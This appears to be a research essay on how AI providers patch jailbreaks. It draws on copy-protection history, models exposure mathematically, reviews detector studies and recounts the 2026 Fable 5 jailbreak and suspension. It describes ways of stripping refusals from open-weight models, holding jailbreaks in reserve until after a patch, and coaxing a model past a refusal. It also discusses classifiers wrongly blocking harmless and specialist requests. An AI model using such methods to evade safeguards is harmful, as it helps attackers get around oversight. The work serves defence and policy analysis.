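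Later defences had a different gap, because their designers assumed that an attacker would retrain the model to make it harmful. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) instead tested simpler attacks that were already well known. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the defence and the test. The models already contained the harmful knowledge, so an attacker only had to extract it.

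Researchers have claimed less for more recent defences. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) describes one that developers can add to a finished model to make the most popular way of removing refusals harder, though it doesn't guarantee safety. That could still reduce the number of altered copies, because 61% of the producers in 10a Labs' data published only one model and might not bother with a difficult one. But one skilled person can publish an altered copy for everyone else, so the added difficulty protects an open-weight model much less than a hosted one, whose provider can block a jailbreak after it spreads.

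A few models may already be harder to alter. Microsoft's Phi models fell from 3.5% of altered models before March 2025 to 1.4% afterwards, even though Microsoft kept releasing new versions. Sokhansanj suggests that their specialised training makes the safeguards harder to remove. People could also have lost interest in the models, just as a game may remain uncracked because nobody cared enough to try.

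### Leaving the knowledge out

Another approach is to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data and training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. On unrelated subjects, they did about as well as models trained on unfiltered data. When the filtered models were then trained on up to 300 million tokens of text covering the missing material, they resisted learning it more than ten times as well as models with earlier defences added after training.

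Leaving knowledge out of a model should work as a safeguard for longer than training the model to refuse, because an attacker has to do more to undo it. A model that refuses still has the knowledge, so removing the refusal exposes all of it at once. If the knowledge is missing, the attacker has to find it, judge whether it is correct and pay for the training. Someone able to do all that may not need the model's help. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes selecting training data as a state-of-the-art way to keep models more benign after people modify them.

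The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt or came from a search tool. A filtered model might therefore be of little use to a novice with no documents but quite useful to someone who has the right papers and wants help understanding them.

Filtering also suits some dangers better than others. A developer can leave out a narrow body of facts about pathogens without much loss, but hacking draws on general programming skill, which is one of the main reasons people want these models. It's also unclear how well filtering works on larger models. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, about 46 times as many as the models in the experiment, and a much more capable model may be able to work out some of what the filter removed. Filtering can't help with models that people have already downloaded.

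### How far open models trail hosted ones

How long a hosted model's safeguards matter depends on its provider's lead over downloadable models. Researchers measure that lead by finding an earlier hosted model that performs about as well as a new downloadable one and comparing their release dates. The estimates below come from AISI, from *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, and from *Open-weight models* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

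| Source | Open model | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading open models | Overall | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

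It isn't clear whether the gap is closing. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking for models released during most of 2025, so open models appear to be catching up by its figures. But Epoch AI's overall estimate rose slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Estimates also depend on the test. *How far behind are open models* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for a test they have seen. All the dated estimates predate the hosted models released in November 2026.

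The gap is longer for someone with only a home computer. About 41% of the entries in 10a Labs' data have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading open models have. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best hosted models within a year. Criminals with some money can avoid that wait by renting servers. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the hosted models they resembled.

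Hosted models lead open-weight models by several months, so a hosted model's safeguards against hacking are useful only for a short time, but that period restarts with each new hosted model. The provider's newest model therefore needs the best protection, while a jailbreak of a year-old model may hardly matter. These estimates don't cover biology. If the leading developers of open-weight models filtered dangerous biological material out of their training data, hosted safeguards for biology could stay useful for much longer, although one capable developer that didn't filter would end the lead.

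Defenders can also use the lead to reduce the danger once open-weight models catch up. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, and gave access only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. About four months later anyone could download GLM-5.3, which produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. But organisations take a median of 87 days to patch exploited flaws, so a four-month lead leaves about a month to find a flaw and write the fix.

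## Mathematical models and retraining experiments on how often to patch

A hosted model may be only a few months ahead of its downloadable rivals, so its provider has good reason to repair jailbreaks quickly. But each repair takes work and can block harmless requests, so the provider needs to know how much it would gain by patching faster. Film studios and broadcasters faced a similar choice long before AI companies did.

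### When one break serves everyone

The best-known argument that patching can't win dates from 2002, when Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, argued that copy protection can't keep popular works from spreading, because one successful break serves everyone. By "darknet" they meant every way of passing on copied files, from swapping discs with friends to file-sharing networks. They made three assumptions:

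- Some users will get any widely distributed work in a form they can copy.
- People will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
- Fast connections link these people to each other.

If all three hold, the number of people who can break a protection hardly matters, since one expert can supply everyone else. The speed of copying matters more. Even sophisticated protection would be useless if copies reached every interested person instantly, while weak protection would work well if people shared only within small, isolated groups, because each group would need its own expert. Real networks fall between these extremes, and Biddle and colleagues called for measuring how fast copies move through them, which is close to measuring the spread lag.

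The argument applies fully to open-weight models, but only partly to hosted ones. The first assumption fails for a hosted model itself, because its users never receive a copy. All three assumptions hold for a jailbreak, since somebody will find one, people like to share them, and a page of text needs almost no bandwidth. But unlike a copied film, a copied prompt can stop working, because the model's owner can change the safeguards it gets around.

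A patch cannot recall dangerous instructions that people have already obtained with a jailbreak, because they can keep them as ordinary files. Patching therefore protects best against people who need the model's help repeatedly, such as someone running a long hacking campaign.

Biddle and colleagues called a system weak if it was "break-once, break everywhere", meaning that a method that defeated one copy would defeat them all. A model with a universal jailbreak is weak in this sense, because the jailbreak works from any account. They also observed that a broadcaster loses more from a leaked key when more customers share it. An AI company could try to limit its losses by varying its safeguards between accounts, but attackers might then open new accounts until they got a weak version.

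### The revocation game

Makers of copy protection expected it to be broken, so they built systems they could update, such as AACS, the encryption on HD DVD and Blu-ray discs. Every AACS player contains secret device keys, which it uses to work out the title key that unlocks each film. If someone extracts a player's device keys, the authority that runs AACS can blacklist those keys so that they won't open any disc made from then on, though they will still open every disc made before.

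Alex Halderman and Ed Felten of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) analysed this system as a game in *AACS* (2007), a series of blog posts. They showed that the authority can sometimes do better by not blacklisting a stolen key. Suppose an attacker keeps the device keys secret so that they won't be blacklisted, and publishes only the title keys of a few films each week. If the authority blacklists the device keys anyway, the attacker no longer has a reason to hide them and can publish them, which unlocks every older disc. An attacker who understands this can release title keys just slowly enough that the authority never blacklists the device keys.

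The provider of a hosted model mostly avoids this dilemma, because a patch covers the whole service and no old discs stay in use. A jailbreaker who publishes a prompt after the provider has blocked it gives others little except ideas for new prompts. The dilemma still applies if the same prompt also works on other companies' models.

In a later part of Princeton CITP's *AACS* series, Felten modeled the contest mathematically. In his model, studios release discs at a steady rate, and the extra revenue from protecting a disc is highest on release day and declines over a commercial lifetime of L days. Attackers break a new player every B days on average, with the same chance of success on any day. They can use each break to decrypt any discs already on sale, but doing so lets the authority blacklist the player.

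Felten found that attackers should hold a new break back until enough films have come out since the last blacklisting, then use it on everything at once. If both sides play as well as they can, the studios keep approximately this share of the revenue that unbreakable protection would have added:

B / (B + L)

The same fraction describes a simple race between a film's earnings and the next break. If breaks take three weeks on average (B) and a film's commercial lifetime is twelve weeks (L), the studios keep 3/15, or 20%, of the earnings. If the two numbers are reversed, they keep 80%. Felten had no good data for either number but guessed that B would be a matter of weeks and L a matter of months, which would leave the studios with a small share.

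### What happened to the discs

The first test was the release of the first discs to exclude the leaked keys, due in shops on 22 May 2007. This was about three months after the first player key appeared online, because the authority had promised player makers 90 days' notice to update their products before it blacklisted their keys. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) reports that SlySoft, an Antiguan company that sold copying software, could already copy the new discs on 17 May.

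SlySoft had apparently extracted a key from another player and kept it secret until the authority had blacklisted all the others. The authority could find and blacklist this key too, but only after another 90-day notice period. Even without that period, it would have needed at least several weeks to get new discs made and shipped.

Felten's model correctly predicted that attackers would keep a break in reserve. But SlySoft used its key before the new discs went on sale, which is sooner than would be optimal in the model. The model assumes that attackers want to cost the studios as much as possible, whereas SlySoft had customers who wanted to copy the latest films.

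That April, the authority also had software player makers update their programs. Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* guessed that attackers would extract keys from the new versions within about three weeks. It argued that, at that speed, the authority would do nearly as well by leaving the stolen keys valid. SlySoft had a key in reserve, so attackers didn't need those three weeks. Later rounds varied widely. In 2008 one new version of the disc keys lasted five days and another was broken on the day it came out, while keys for two more took about six months to appear publicly.

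The authority also made the first leak worse than it had to be. All the discs made until then used the same set of processing keys, an intermediate step between device keys and title keys, so a single leaked key opened all of them. According to Princeton CITP, the authority could have used different sets on different discs. The attacker would then have had to extract and publish many keys, each of which would have helped identify the player they came from. Even the single key narrowed the source to about 0.2% of possible players.

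Jailbreakers can hold methods in reserve too. If someone has five private jailbreaks and each patch blocks one, monthly patches would block them all in five months and weekly patches in five weeks. This only works if the provider notices each jailbreak soon after someone starts using it. A good patch might also block several at once.

### Television piracy and remote updates

The US satellite broadcaster DirecTV was more like the provider of a hosted model, because it could change its customers' equipment by sending a signal. Each receiver used a smart card that recorded which channels the customer had paid for, and pirates sold altered cards that unlocked every channel. According to the Department of Justice, US customs agents sold 3,577 pirated cards through their own website in one undercover operation, and DirecTV shut the cards down remotely in July 1999. Such cards cost about $325 to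 $425 each on the black market.

The Register's *DirecTV attacks hacked smart cards* (2001) describes a four-year contest over one series of cards. DirecTV first broadcast a program that found altered cards and damaged them, and pirates responded by making their cards impossible to rewrite. The company then began sending every card small updates, a few bytes at a time, and had its receivers reject any card that lacked them, which forced pirates to keep up. By November 2000 it had sent 63 updates. Together the updates formed a program, which DirecTV used on 21 January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl, to disable the hacked cards permanently.

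A pirate website estimated that the strike hit 75% to 80% of hacked cards, according to Next TV's *DirecTV Drops Bomb Before the Big Game*. Reports of the total range from thousands of cards in The Register to hundreds of thousands in the Los Angeles Business Journal. But devices that used a computer to imitate a card reportedly survived, and dozens of websites later advertised fixes, according to Next TV's *Black Sunday Fix Is in for DBS Pirates*. DirecTV's spokesman, Robert Mercer, called such measures "a short-term solution".

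None of these reports gives the number of pirates who were watching again a month later, so we can't tell from them how much protected time the strike gained. An AI company has some advantages over DirecTV. It can check every request, whereas DirecTV couldn't tell whether a particular viewer was using a hacked card. Pirates could also study each update on their own cards, and they worked out what the program would do before DirecTV used it. But a patch is less of a deterrent to jailbreakers, because someone who copied a jailbreak from a forum loses nothing when it stops working, while a pirate who lost a card had to replace something worth hundreds of dollars.

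### How much time each schedule leaves exposed

A simple model shows how the frequency of patches affects exposure. Suppose that new breaks arrive at random at an average rate of r per day, and that every C days the provider releases a patch that closes all the breaks found so far. The chance that a safeguard is still unbroken t days after a patch is e^(−rt). Adding up these chances over a whole cycle gives an average of (1 − e^(−rC))/r unbroken days. Dividing by C gives the unbroken share of the time, and the rest is exposed:

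exposed share = 1 − (1 − e^(−rC)) / (rC)

With one break every 20 days on average, r is 0.05. This table gives the exposed share for that rate and for two others:

| Time between patches | One break per 100 days | One break per 20 days | One break per 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.5% | 2.5% | 9% |
| 7 days | 3% | 16% | 46% |
| 14 days | 7% | 28% | 66% |
| 30 days | 14% | 48% | 83% |
| 90 days | 34% | 78% | 94% |

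When patches come much more often than breaks, the formula is close to rC/2, because a break typically happens about halfway through a cycle and stays open for the rest. Patching twice as often then has the same effect as making the safeguard twice as hard to break. The approximation fails when breaks are frequent. With a break every five days, moving from quarterly to monthly patches only reduces the exposed share from 94% to 83%.

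Anthropic's target for public universal jailbreaks is at most one exposed day in every five to ten. In the model, if such jailbreaks appeared every 20 days, the provider would have to patch about every nine days to stay below one exposed day in five, and about every four days to stay below one in ten.

### Patching after detection

Providers often patch when they learn of a jailbreak rather than on a scheduled date. In that case, the average cycle consists of 1/r unbroken days followed by D exposed days, where D is the time to notice the break plus the time to repair it. The exposed share is D divided by the length of the cycle. If a break comes on average 20 days after each patch, is detected immediately and takes two days to repair, the exposed share is 2/22, or about 9%.

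If people use each jailbreak for 30 days before the provider notices, the exposed share rises to 32/52, or 62%. Cutting the repair from two days to one would lower it only to 61%, while halving the time to detection would lower it to 46%. A company that can retrain a classifier in hours may therefore gain much more by improving monitoring than by speeding up repairs.

The unbroken share in this model, (1/r) / (1/r + D), has the same form as Felten's result for the studios. The studios did well if the time between breaks was long compared with how long a film kept earning, which they could hardly change. An AI company does well if the time between breaks is long compared with how long a break stays open, which the company can shorten.

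### What the arithmetic assumes

The most important assumption is that a patch closes the hole. In the scheduled version, each patch also closes breaks the provider doesn't know about, which is optimistic. Suppose that breaks arrive every 20 days and the provider patches daily, but each patch has only a one-in-ten chance of closing an open hole. A break then lasts 9.5 days on average, and the exposed share is about 32%. A weekly patch that always worked would halve that share.

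The detection version assumes that one repair fixes every jailbreak that works at the time. If each jailbreak instead needs its own repair and works for 32 days, these periods overlap, and at least one jailbreak works about 80% of the time instead of 62%.

Breaks may also not arrive at random. An attacker who knows the patch schedule can hold a new break until just after a patch and then use it for a full cycle, and one with a reserve of breaks can do this every time. A reserve like SlySoft's could push the exposed share towards 100%, even if attackers rarely find new breaks. Irregular patches would at least make the timing harder to exploit.

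The exposed share also doesn't measure harm. It leaves out the spread lag, so it counts a day when one person has a weak jailbreak the same as a day when thousands have a strong one.

### A detector that retrains every week

*JailbreaksOverTime* tested whether regular updates keep a real detector effective. The researchers assembled 3,900 jailbreak attempts and 19,650 harmless requests, dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and tracked how many jailbreaks it missed during the next nine. When the detector was set to block one harmless request in 1,000, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

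Retraining the jailbreak detector every week kept its miss rate at 0.3%. The detector classified the latest requests, and the researchers retrained it on those classifications as if they were all correct. This worked as well as having people label the requests, because jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the detector to recognise most of the new ones.

Retraining every month did as well as retraining every week, at least on the last month of data. The quality of the first labels mattered more. When people labelled only the first week of data, and the detector blocked up to three harmless requests in 1,000, it missed 2.7% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining and 4.4% with monthly retraining. Retraining with human labels kept the misses at 0.2% on both schedules. A provider with poor labels may therefore need to update more often than one with good labels.

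These results probably make patching look easier than it is, because the study assumes that attackers don't know about the detector or try to get around it. People wrote these prompts to get past ChatGPT's safeguards, not the detector. If the detector had been running on a public service, people would have reworded blocked prompts until something got through, and the misses would probably have risen faster. The study also leaves out jailbreaks that take several messages.

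The pace of change is also partly simulated. About 3,000 of the attempts came from only 76 prompts on a website where users voted for jailbreaks that worked. The researchers used the votes to estimate which prompts people would have tried each day. With so few prompts, the detector could have missed a handful of them almost every time and still had an average miss rate of only 5.5%.

The detector did much worse on unfamiliar attacks. The researchers tested it on two kinds of automatically generated jailbreak. Of the attempts that produced harmful answers, it caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. A second system, which replaces the request in a suspicious prompt with other forbidden requests and checks whether the model answers those too, caught 51% and 79% respectively. It was less accurate on ordinary jailbreaks, so the researchers suggest using it to alert human analysts to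 new threats.

### Learning from one example

*Rapid Response* examines the next step, when a provider has seen a new kind of jailbreak and wants to block similar ones. The researchers used six jailbreaking strategies against three language models, each protected by a classifier that checked requests. They gave the defence one successful example of each strategy, then had another AI model write up to 1,000 similar prompts per strategy. The best method retrained the classifier on these prompts and harmless ones.

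The repair reduced the success rate of attacks of the same kind more than 240-fold, and that of altered versions 15-fold. An attack that had worked 30% of the time before would now work about once in 800 attempts, and an altered version about once in 50. If the attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 altered prompts would have about an 87% chance of getting at least one through. The repair would stop most casual users but might only slow down a persistent attacker.

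Much of the method's success came from the extra prompts. It let through 12% of attacks on average when it learned only from the original examples, compared with about 1.3% when it had all the generated ones. Using a more capable AI model to write the prompts helped less. A provider can therefore improve a patch by using more computing power, without waiting for more people to attack its model.

The altered attacks were fixed in advance, so this experiment also leaves out attackers who study a new patch and look for a way around it. The researchers acknowledge that people who knew how the defence worked might design attacks against it. They also assume that the provider can spot a successful jailbreak afterwards, but the detector in *JailbreaksOverTime* usually missed unfamiliar kinds of attack.

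How well rapid repair works also depends on how much damage each failure does. It can work well if an attacker needs many conversations over a long period, or if people usually test a jailbreak on something minor, such as swearing, before using it for anything dangerous. The researchers say it may not be enough on its own when a single answer could cause serious harm.

### The cost of patching too often

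Nothing in the exposure formula discourages a provider from patching every hour. Suppose, however, that releasing a patch does as much harm as K days of exposure, through staff time, new errors and wrongly blocked users. The average daily cost is then about rC/2 + K/C, which is lowest when

C = √(2K/r)

If a break occurs every 20 days and releasing a patch is as bad as a tenth of a day of exposure, the best interval between patches is two days. If releasing a patch is as bad as a full day of exposure, the best interval is about six days. Because of the square root, a provider that faces four times as many breaks should patch only twice as often. K is hard to choose because it requires comparing the harm of a jailbreak with the harm of refusing legitimate work.

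Even a low error rate affects many people, because most requests are harmless. If one request in 1,000 is a jailbreak attempt, a million requests would include 1,000 jailbreaks. The retrained detector in *JailbreaksOverTime* would catch 997 of them but also block about 1,000 harmless requests, so about half of its blocks would be mistakes.

Both experiments may also understate the effect on specialists, such as biologists, because they measured wrongful blocks mostly on everyday chatbot requests, and *Rapid Response* used a set filtered to remove inappropriate content. If every patch added as many wrongful blocks on advanced biology questions as the patch in Anthropic's retraining trial did, these blocks would accumulate unless the company also corrected the old ones, so K would grow with every patch.

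Old jailbreak prompts can also return. A provider that retrains often might want to save money by leaving out examples its detector already handles well. *JailbreaksOverTime* found that a detector retrained on only the half of the data it was least sure about did no better than one that was never retrained. A new model can also bring back old vulnerabilities, as DeepSeek's did. Keeping and retesting old examples makes each patch more expensive as the collection grows.

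### Why some gaps will remain

Frequent patching relies on classifiers, and Quanta Magazine points out that using small ones saves computation but limits security, because a small filter has less computing power than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this limit exists for some models, where no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful requests from innocent ones. The proof assumes, as is standard in cryptography, that some puzzles take a set amount of computation and have no shortcut.

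A provider could avoid this gap by making the filter as powerful as the model. That would be expensive, and Ball and colleagues ask how anyone would then make sure the filter itself was safe.

Checking the model's answers gives a filter more information, but a second theorem shows that even a filter more powerful than the model can fail when an answer's harm is hard to judge. An example is a business plan that subtly disadvantages certain customers. A filter on answers is easy to build if harmful answers are easy to recognise, so checking answers should work better for a recognisable weapons recipe than for advice whose effects only become clear later.

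The theorems show that gaps can exist, but not how common they are in real products. Ball and colleagues built a special model for the proof and accept that its behaviour may be contrived. But they argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them, and cite a 2016 attack on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum that took more than $60 million.

The results also apply to filters that have no access to the model's internal activity. Anthropic's least compute-intensive system starts by monitoring that activity, so it can use computation the model has already done. This may put the system partly outside the theorem, but it doesn't prove that the system has no gaps.

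The theorem is a reason to doubt that filters alone could ever bring r in the patching formula down to zero for every model. It doesn't rule out a large reduction in r. Going from a break every five days to one every 100 would cut the exposed share under weekly patching from 46% to 3%, though the provider could never stop patching.

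## Disclosure studies and the Fable 5 suspension of 2026

A provider that must keep patching indefinitely needs people to report flaws. Since the early 2000s, researchers have studied how publishing software flaws affects attackers and the companies that must fix the flaws. The same questions became urgent for AI in June 2026, when a report of a jailbreak led to the worldwide suspension of Fable 5 three days after its release.

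### What to do with a flaw

Someone who finds a flaw has four main options. They can keep it secret, to use it themselves or sell it to an exploit broker. They can report it privately to the maker and never publish it. They can tell the maker first and publish after allowing time for a repair, which is called coordinated disclosure. Or they can publish immediately, which informs the maker and attackers at the same time.

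The main argument for publishing is that it puts pressure on the maker. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) turned this argument into a mathematical model in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. In simplified form, a faster repair costs the maker more, but users lose money for as long as the flaw stays open. If C is the cost of the repair, L is the users' losses and λ is the share of those losses that the maker bears, for instance through lost customers, the maker tries to minimise

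C + λL

The total cost to everyone is C + L. Because λ is normally less than one, the maker takes longer to make the repair than would be best for everyone. If losses build up steadily and halving the repair time doubles the cost of the repair, a maker that bears a quarter of the losses will take twice as long as it should.

A publication deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry, because losses grow faster once more attackers know about the flaw. Arora, Telang and Xu conclude that whoever sets the disclosure rules should shorten the deadline to speed up the patch. They also show that extra time doesn't always produce a better patch. But publishing immediately leaves users facing informed attackers before there is a patch to install.

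In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) measured how publishing a flaw affects how soon the software's maker patches it, using records from SecurityFocus, a security website, and CERT, a US centre that coordinates reports of flaws. Publication made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if a maker had a 2% chance of patching a secret flaw on any day, publication would raise the chance to almost 5%, and the average wait would fall from 50 days to a little over 20. Open-source developers released patches faster than other makers, and makers patched severe flaws sooner.

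This wasn't an experiment, so some of the difference could come from the kinds of flaws people chose to publish. The data are also more than 15 years old, and many makers have since set up teams to handle outside reports. But the effect is in the direction the model predicts.

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), law professor Peter Swire asked when secrecy helps defenders. Publishing a fact can help attackers, defenders or both, so whether secrecy helps depends on which side would gain more from publication. Swire argued that a hidden defence works best against a first attack. It becomes less useful if attackers can try many times, learn from each attempt and share what they learn, unless the defender can change the defence before the next attack.

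By these criteria, hiding how a classifier works gives a provider little lasting protection. Attackers can send the classifier thousands of prompts, see which ones it blocks and share the results on a forum. But the provider of a hosted model can change the classifier between attacks, so secrecy probably protects a hosted model better than it protects a program already on customers' computers.

### Why jailbreaks fit these models badly

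Coordinated disclosure assumes that the flaw will eventually be fixed, and that publishing the details will then do little harm to anyone who has installed the patch. Repairs to a model's safeguards are rarely that complete. In *Rapid Response*, retrained classifiers blocked the original attack much better than altered versions of it. A researcher who publishes the prompt after the repair may still be giving readers a good starting point for an attack that works.

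Publishing a jailbreak also helps defenders less than publishing a software flaw does. When a software flaw becomes public, a company that uses the program can switch off the affected feature or watch for attacks until a patch arrives. Nobody outside the provider can do much about a jailbreak of a hosted model. Attackers can paste a published prompt without understanding why it works. Exploiting a software flaw used to require more skill, but AI agents have started to reduce the skill needed by writing attacks from published descriptions of flaws.

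The people a jailbreak harms are often not the provider's customers. If someone uses a chatbot to plan a break-in, the victim may never have had an account, and so can't punish the provider by leaving. The model's λ may therefore be lower for jailbreaks than for ordinary software, which would strengthen the case for outside pressure. But prompts are easy to copy, which is a reason to keep them private. One compromise is to disclose that a jailbreak exists, with evidence of how serious it is, but withhold the prompt.

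When a technique works on several companies' models, a researcher who reports it to only one company leaves the others exposed. Reporting it to all of them makes a leak more likely, and safe publication has to wait for the slowest company. Flaws in software components that many programs share raise a similar problem, but the same patch can often be used in all of those programs, whereas each AI company has to adjust its own safeguards.

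### Proposals for reporting, and what bounties pay for

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) address these problems in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They propose three changes:

- a standard form for reporting AI flaws, with rules of conduct for the researchers who look for them
- disclosure programmes with a broad scope at every major provider, which would promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules
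- shared infrastructure that passes each report to all the companies and other groups that the flaw may affect

The third proposal directly addresses jailbreaks that work on several models. It would also collect many unrepaired jailbreaks in one place, so the people running it would need very good security. The promise of legal protection matters because testing a safeguard usually means breaking the provider's terms of use, and a researcher who reports a jailbreak admits to doing so.

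Bounties for jailbreaks are fairly new. In Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), Michael Sellitto of Anthropic said that many AI companies' bounty programmes had specifically excluded jailbreaks. Anthropic was offering up to $15,000 at the time. It raised the maximum to $25,000 in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, for universal jailbreaks of a safeguard it had not yet released.

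Other companies' terms vary. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer all ten of its biology questions, and required participants to sign a confidentiality agreement. Google launched a bounty for AI products that October but excluded jailbreaks, which it asked people to report through the products.

A confidentiality agreement turns coordinated disclosure into a purely private report. This keeps the prompt away from attackers, but it also removes the deadline that, in Arora, Telang and Xu's model, makes companies act faster. A company that pays for confidentiality therefore has to push itself to act quickly.

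### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work. Fable 5's safeguards were therefore the main barrier between the general public and the strongest hacking model available. Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on them in the month before the launch.

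Testers had already made some progress against the safeguards. CNAS, a Washington think tank, notes in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that the model's documentation described a jailbreak by AISI. The institute had developed it within hours for single exchanges and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, so it presumably considered this one too narrow to count.

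Pliny made the claim shortly after the release. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what Pliny said were the model's hidden instructions. Anthropic examined the examples and said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. It also said that a wider review of recent use had found no sign of anyone getting dangerous content past the classifiers.

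The disagreement was partly about which safeguard has to fail before a model counts as jailbroken. Pliny had persuaded the model to continue after it refused, which Anthropic called a well-known limitation of almost all language models. The company's strongest protections are separate classifiers, and it said these had held. In *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, Schneier (2026) nevertheless treated the restriction on cyberattacks as bypassed.

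The key report came from researchers at Amazon, who didn't publish it. Katie Moussouris, who helped create Microsoft's and the Pentagon's first bug bounties, read a copy and described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers had given several Claude models open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but did repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

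Anthropic adds that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. This may be the same output described differently, since one way to test a patch is to attempt the attack it should stop.

The report reached the government quickly. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that on Friday 12 June the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. An earlier Fortune article (2026) said it was unclear when Amazon had first contacted Anthropic. That date would show whether this was a coordinated disclosure that moved too fast or a report that largely bypassed Anthropic.

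Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department at 5:21 that afternoon, Washington time. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that it was an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The order covered all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

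### Two accounts of the directive

The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter cited laws that let the government control exports of civilian technology with possible uses in intelligence. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that administration officials worried about how soon people had jailbroken the model and thought foreign adversaries could do whatever American researchers had done.

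David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, gave its version the next day. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports him as saying that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, that the government had warned Anthropic, and that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had then refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Sacks said the government had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic patched the jailbreak.

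A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the warning came with no earlier sign that the government saw a security threat, and that the company had 90 minutes to respond. Even the quick classifier repair in Anthropic's retraining trial would have taken longer than that, including deployment. But the company had enough time to withdraw the model, which the administration had also offered as an option.

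Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the company received verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic said other public models could find the same minor flaws without any bypass. It argued that applying this standard to everyone would essentially stop all releases of leading models, because every safeguard has some narrow jailbreak. Anthropic didn't object to the government having the power to block a dangerous model, but it wanted a law setting out a fair and open process.

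Dozens of security professionals supported the company in an open letter. They wrote that models like Fable 5 were good at finding flaws but not uniquely good, and that people could reproduce the reported results with competing models, including Chinese ones. They added that the safeguards were already so sensitive that security workers had joked about them on launch day.

The letter is weaker evidence than its list of names suggests, because Moussouris acknowledged that the other signatories had not read Amazon's report. Moussouris is the only outside expert known to have read it, and did so because Anthropic provided it and asked for an opinion. But Moussouris also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, and had spent years helping to renegotiate an international export agreement whose 2013 wording accidentally covered ordinary work on fixing flaws.

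Politicians mostly questioned the procedure. Senator Mark Warner accepted that some models might need export restrictions but wanted clear rules and consistent standards. Six days after the directive, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) called it a significant new use of government power that raised questions for the whole industry.

The government's strongest argument is that nobody could be sure on 12 June how much the technique could unlock. A bypass that unlocks one borderline task sometimes leads to a broader bypass, and AISI had extended its own jailbreak in days. If officials believed that Fable 5 could help attackers break into banks or power systems, waiting for a full assessment also carried a risk. Later evidence supports Anthropic's view of how dangerous the reported behaviour was, but it doesn't settle whether a temporary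 suspension was unreasonable given what officials knew at the time.

### The repair and its price

Anthropic spent the next two weeks examining the report with the government and Amazon. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but the results are consistent with what the open letter's signatories had argued.

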